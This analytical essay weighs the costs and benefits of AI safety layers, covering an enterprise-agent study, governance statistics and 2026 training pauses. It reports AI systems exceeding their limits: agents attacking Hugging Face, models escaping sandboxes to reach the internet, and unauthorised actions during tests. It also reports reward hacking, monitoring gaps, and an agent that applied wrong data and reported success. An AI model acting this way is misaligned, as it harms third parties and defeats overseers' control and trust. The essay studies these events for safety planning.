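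The shop could also run the layer silently on real requests, recording what it would have blocked. This reveals false alarms without affecting customers, but it doesn't show how fraudsters will respond once the layer starts blocking them. Some will give up and others will look for a way round it.

Many companies would have to build some of these tests themselves. Menninger told ITPro that ISG evaluated more than two dozen vendors and found that fewer than a fifth fully met its criteria for A/B testing, and only a third fully met those for agent evaluation.

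### An agent with its layers on and off

Vals AI's paired scores for Fable 5 measured completed work but not the harm prevented. Sohail and Haider (2026) measured both on a small scale in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*. They tested an agent they had built into business software for managing clients, tasks and invoices. A user types a request, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, chooses among six actions.

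Several safety layers sit between the model and the software. One hides actions the user isn't permitted to take. Another checks the details before anything changes, returns a specific error if any are missing, and prompts the user to choose a client if a name matches several. An approval step holds sensitive or multi-step jobs until the user confirms them.

Sohail and Haider ran each of 25 scenarios twice, once with these layers on and once with them off. The software's own access controls stayed on both times, as they would in most companies.

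| | Layers on | Layers off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenarios with the right outcome | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Harmful changes to records | 0 | 2 |
| Average time per routine action | About 6.0 s | About 4.5 s |
| Scenarios in which a person had to step in | 8 | 0 |

The constrained agent was a third slower per action but completed more tasks. Sohail and Haider had expected the layers to add friction, but the improvement in completion surprised them. One reason for it was that the layers gave the model specific error messages. When a user asked for a new client record for "Acme", the checking layer reported that the email address and phone number were missing, and the model requested them. With the layers off, the model received only a general failure message, guessed at values, and succeeded on its third attempt. Sohail and Haider counted both runs as completed, though a record with guessed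 contact details might cause trouble later.

The two harmful changes came from ambiguous names. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to update John's phone number when there were three clients called John. The agent listed all three when the layers were on, but with them off it picked one, applied the wrong data and reported success. The software's access controls couldn't catch this, because the user was allowed to edit any of the three records.

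The percentages reported for each kind of scenario imply these counts:

| Kind of scenario | Right outcome, layers on | Right outcome, layers off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests the system should not carry out | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete requests | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Ambiguous names | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Multi-step jobs | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Routine requests | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Only one of the six extra successes was a routine request, and the paper is inconsistent about that one, since its discussion describes the two versions as equal on routine work. Sohail and Haider deliberately included more difficult cases than a normal working day would bring, so the advantage in completed tasks would probably be much smaller in ordinary use.

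On routine work alone, the layers may have reduced output. At 4.5 seconds per action, the unconstrained agent could attempt 800 actions an hour. If it failed one in six, it would complete 667, compared with 600 for the constrained agent. But that failure rate comes from one failure in six trials, which are too few to be reliable, and few companies need an agent to work on client records continuously.

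Staff time probably matters more. Sohail and Haider estimate from industry benchmarks, without timing anyone, that a person needs 81 seconds for a typical action. If staff redid every failed task by hand at that speed and each of the eight interventions took a minute, the constrained agent would need 10.7 minutes of staff time for the 25 scenarios. The unconstrained agent would need 10.8 minutes, plus the time to find and repair the two wrong records. If each intervention took only 20 seconds, the constrained agent would need about 5.4 minutes. Sohail and Haider don't report how long the interventions took, so it's unclear which agent needs less staff time.

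The failed multi-step jobs are weak evidence for human approval. With approval switched off, the model sent all the actions in rapid succession, and every multi-step job failed. Sohail and Haider conclude that the pause for approval gave the work necessary structure. But software could also wait for one step to finish before starting the next, for example by creating a client before invoicing them, which might have prevented the failures without taking anyone's time.

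The comparison also cannot show which layers are worth keeping, because Sohail and Haider switched them on and off together and left tests of single layers for later work. The permission layer may have prevented no harm in these scenarios, because when it was off, the software's own controls rejected all three unauthorised actions, though with a less helpful message.

They argue that repeating the trials wouldn't change the results for layers that consist of fixed code, such as the permission layer. That is reasonable, but the layer that detects ambiguous names is different, because it worked in only three cases out of four. By the rule for clean tests, finding no harmful changes in 25 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, which is higher than the 8% seen with the layers off.

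Sohail and Haider tested their own design, so the study is also not independent, and they used only one company's software and one inexpensive model. A stronger model might ask which John the user meant without a layer to prompt it. The study is good evidence that safety layers can increase useful work, but it doesn't show whether another company's layers do.

Sohail and Haider combine their results into a single score:

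safety-adjusted utility = completion rate × (1 − rate of harmful actions)

This gives 92% with the layers on and 62.6% with them off. The formula counts each harmful change twice, since the task also counts as failed, and gives all harmful changes the same weight. A note on the wrong client's record lowers the score as much as a payment of $1 million to a stranger. The formula also leaves out time, running costs and interventions, so a company would still need a ledger.

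### A saturation index

In *The Safety Saturation Problem in Enterprise AI*, Bhatnagar (2026) proposes a Safety Saturation Index, meant to measure when a company's combined controls begin to suppress legitimate work. He argues that beyond some threshold, stacked controls interact in ways that make a system slower and its answers vaguer, and that users start working around the controls.

The shop's two layers show why it makes sense to measure safety layers together. The measurement should also include users' workarounds. If the insurer's staff paste claims into a personal chatbot because the official agent keeps refusing, the company loses the agent's work and the protection its safety layers were supposed to provide.

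The evidence for the index is thin, however. Bhatnagar published the proposal on Technical Disclosure Commons. The abstract reports a "strong correlation" between high scores and complaints that systems are slow or over-filtered, but gives no formula, sample size or figures. If the index counts delays and refusals, we would expect it to correlate with complaints about them whether or not the controls were worthwhile.

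Complaints also mostly reflect the harm a layer does. The shop's first layer wrongly blocks 30 customers a day, and some will complain, but nobody reports the mistaken refunds to strangers that it prevents. An index validated only against complaints could classify this layer as saturation even though it more than doubles the agent's net value.

Crowding out doesn't require a tipping point or complicated interactions either. In the shop's ledger, the second layer costs almost exactly as much as the first but prevents less harm. A researcher could test whether the index adds anything by fixing the threshold in advance, then removing one layer at random from systems above and below it. If the index works, removing a layer should raise net value mainly in systems above the threshold.

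### Does governance speed up deployment?

Safety work could also add capacity by getting more systems into use. Iannopollo told ITPro that failing to expand a pilot is one of the most common results of not having the right governance from the start. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) reports that companies using AI governance tools put over 12 times as many AI projects into production, and those using evaluation tools put nearly six times as many. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, calculated these figures from the usage records of more than 20,000 customers. It calls governance "the precondition" for deploying agents at scale.

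According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the figures compare firms that use governance tools with the average firm, and they show a correlation. They can't be projected statistically to companies in general, although a Databricks director told the outlet that such a large customer base should make them broadly meaningful. The main problem is that firms with governance tools may differ from other firms in many other ways, and a large number of customers doesn't fix that.

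Experience with AI is an obvious one. A bank with a hundred data scientists is likely to have both more AI projects and more governance than a company that bought its first chatbot in the spring. The following fictional figures show how much this could matter, assuming that governance tools have no effect whatever:

| | Firms | Firms with governance tools | Average projects in production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
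| Experienced | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| New to AI | 950 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 2.95 |

Experienced firms have 40 projects each and new firms have one, whether or not they have governance tools. The 50 firms with the tools average 36.1 projects, about 12 times the overall average, because most of them are experienced.

Causation could also run the other way, because a company with many projects has more to govern. Databricks reports that use of its governance product, AI Gateway, grew sevenfold between January and October 2025. At least six-sevenths of the customers using it in October were therefore not using it in January, and it could not have helped with any projects they launched before adopting it.

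Databricks also counts the projects in production rather than the share of projects that get there. A firm that starts 120 projects and launches 12 has twelve times as many in production as a firm that starts 10 and launches one, but the same success rate. Databricks sells the tools in question, so it has a commercial reason to present the correlation as a benefit of governance.

Neither Databricks nor the analysts quoted by ITPro separate the effect of governance from that of experience. Databricks could start by following the same customers before and after they adopt the tools, and comparing them with similar customers who adopt later. A company with 60 planned projects could run a better test by randomly choosing 30 to receive governance support from the beginning, then comparing how many projects in each group reached production, how long they took, and what went wrong afterwards. Without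 a record of what went wrong, the company couldn't tell whether it was approving good systems faster or bad ones.

Sohail and Haider avoided this kind of confounding by comparing two versions of one system in one company. But their system was already in use, so the results cover completed tasks, not launch speed.

Governance could still plausibly speed up deployment. Some boards will launch an agent only if it is protected, and a company that settles its rules early avoids some rework. But a twelvefold difference between dissimilar firms is very weak evidence of the size of that effect.

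### Capacity lost to safety failures

A system that causes serious harm may have to stop working while its owner finds out why, so a fair ledger counts that lost work among the losses a layer can prevent. If the shop shut its agent down for two weeks after a major mistake, it would lose $44,520 at $3,180 a day. The second layer, which loses $216 a day in the original ledger, would pay for itself if it also prevented one such shutdown about every 200 days.

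The largest AI developers suffered losses of this kind in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

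The failure in one model delayed work on others. Astra was not involved in the attack, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. The delay was partly due to evidence that Astra itself had reached a critical level of hacking ability.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and the agents found ways to escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

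Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar interruptions. Some began after Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Others began months earlier, after Anthropic found that its models were learning to cheat in training (reward hacking).

| Company | Work affected | Duration | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
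| Anthropic | Training of Mythos Preview | Three days of training discarded in February | Signs of reward hacking |
| Anthropic | Changes to training environments | About a month from April | Faulty environments and accidental training on models' private reasoning |
| Anthropic | Usual work of about 150 product engineers | From early April; most teams finished by early summer | Precautionary security drive |
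| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | Attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The attack and Astra's hacking ability |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity evaluations by outside partners | Resumed by 31 August | Unauthorised actions during tests |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | Unauthorised actions during tests |
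| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Research model reached the internet |

Most of these are capacity losses caused by safety failures. The researchers and computers were ready to work, but the companies couldn't rely on the containment or the training environments. Better isolation beforehand would have let more of the work continue. Counting the pauses only as capacity lost to caution would miss this and make it seem that a lack of safeguards uses up no capacity.

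Anthropic moved 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) includes the move in its account of the company's response, but dates it to April, three months before the incidents became public. Anthropic says it acted because its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It also rotated some researchers into security and paused most new product features. If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, the company used about 37 engineer-years. This was preventive work, and it belongs with safety overhead unless Anthropic was catching up on work it should have done earlier.

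None of the companies' accounts quantifies the lost work, and the lengths of the pauses overstate it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued during OpenAI's summer pause. Anthropic's teams used the April freeze to test and repair their training environments. They found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, so some of the month's work would have been necessary anyway.

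The companies also chose how long to stop. Nolan notes that both were reportedly preparing to go public and seemed to be competing to appear more careful about safety. A pause might therefore have lasted longer than the technical repairs required, though it might equally have been too short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

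Failures can also leave lasting overhead. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and that they might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The company can reduce some of this friction later. IT Brief New Zealand reports that in another case, OpenAI resumed internal use of a misbehaving model under deliberately conservative controls and then adjusted them.

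### Which guardrail would have helped?

The incidents show that safety failures can be expensive, but a company can credit a guardrail with avoiding that expense only if the guardrail would have stopped the failure. Anthropic's July incidents happened because somebody left internet access open in an outside company's test environment. The models were deliberately running without their cybersecurity safeguards. A better biology classifier would not have prevented the incidents, but checking that the environment was sealed might have, at very little cost.

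OpenAI says its tests after the Hugging Face attack indicate that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. If so, the company already had a suitable layer and wasn't using it where the agents were running. The test result is stronger evidence than the size of the loss, but it comes from OpenAI and concerns a single attack that its engineers had already studied.

Anthropic also trained an experimental model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating, then placed it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its sandbox and attacked simulated infrastructure. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The company takes this as a sign that its effort to remove faulty environments was worthwhile.

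The experiment supports the idea that faulty environments can produce dangerous behaviour. It probably exaggerates the benefit of the clean-up, because Anthropic chose environments it knew were faulty. In its normal mix, the problems it found during the freeze affected little more than a tenth of the total. The clean-up was also incomplete. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

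A guardrail that prevents an incident may still use up more capacity than the interruption would have. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (the running of models) it monitors, though the share varies widely. Over a year, that is 73 days' worth of the monitored computing. A complete two-week stop loses 14 days' worth, so on computing alone the monitoring would have to prevent about five such stops a year to make up for what it uses. This comparison omits the losses from a late release, which can be far greater than those from idle computers, and the damage to companies like Hugging Face. Monitoring on that scale therefore has to be justified mainly by those larger losses, for which OpenAI gives no figures.
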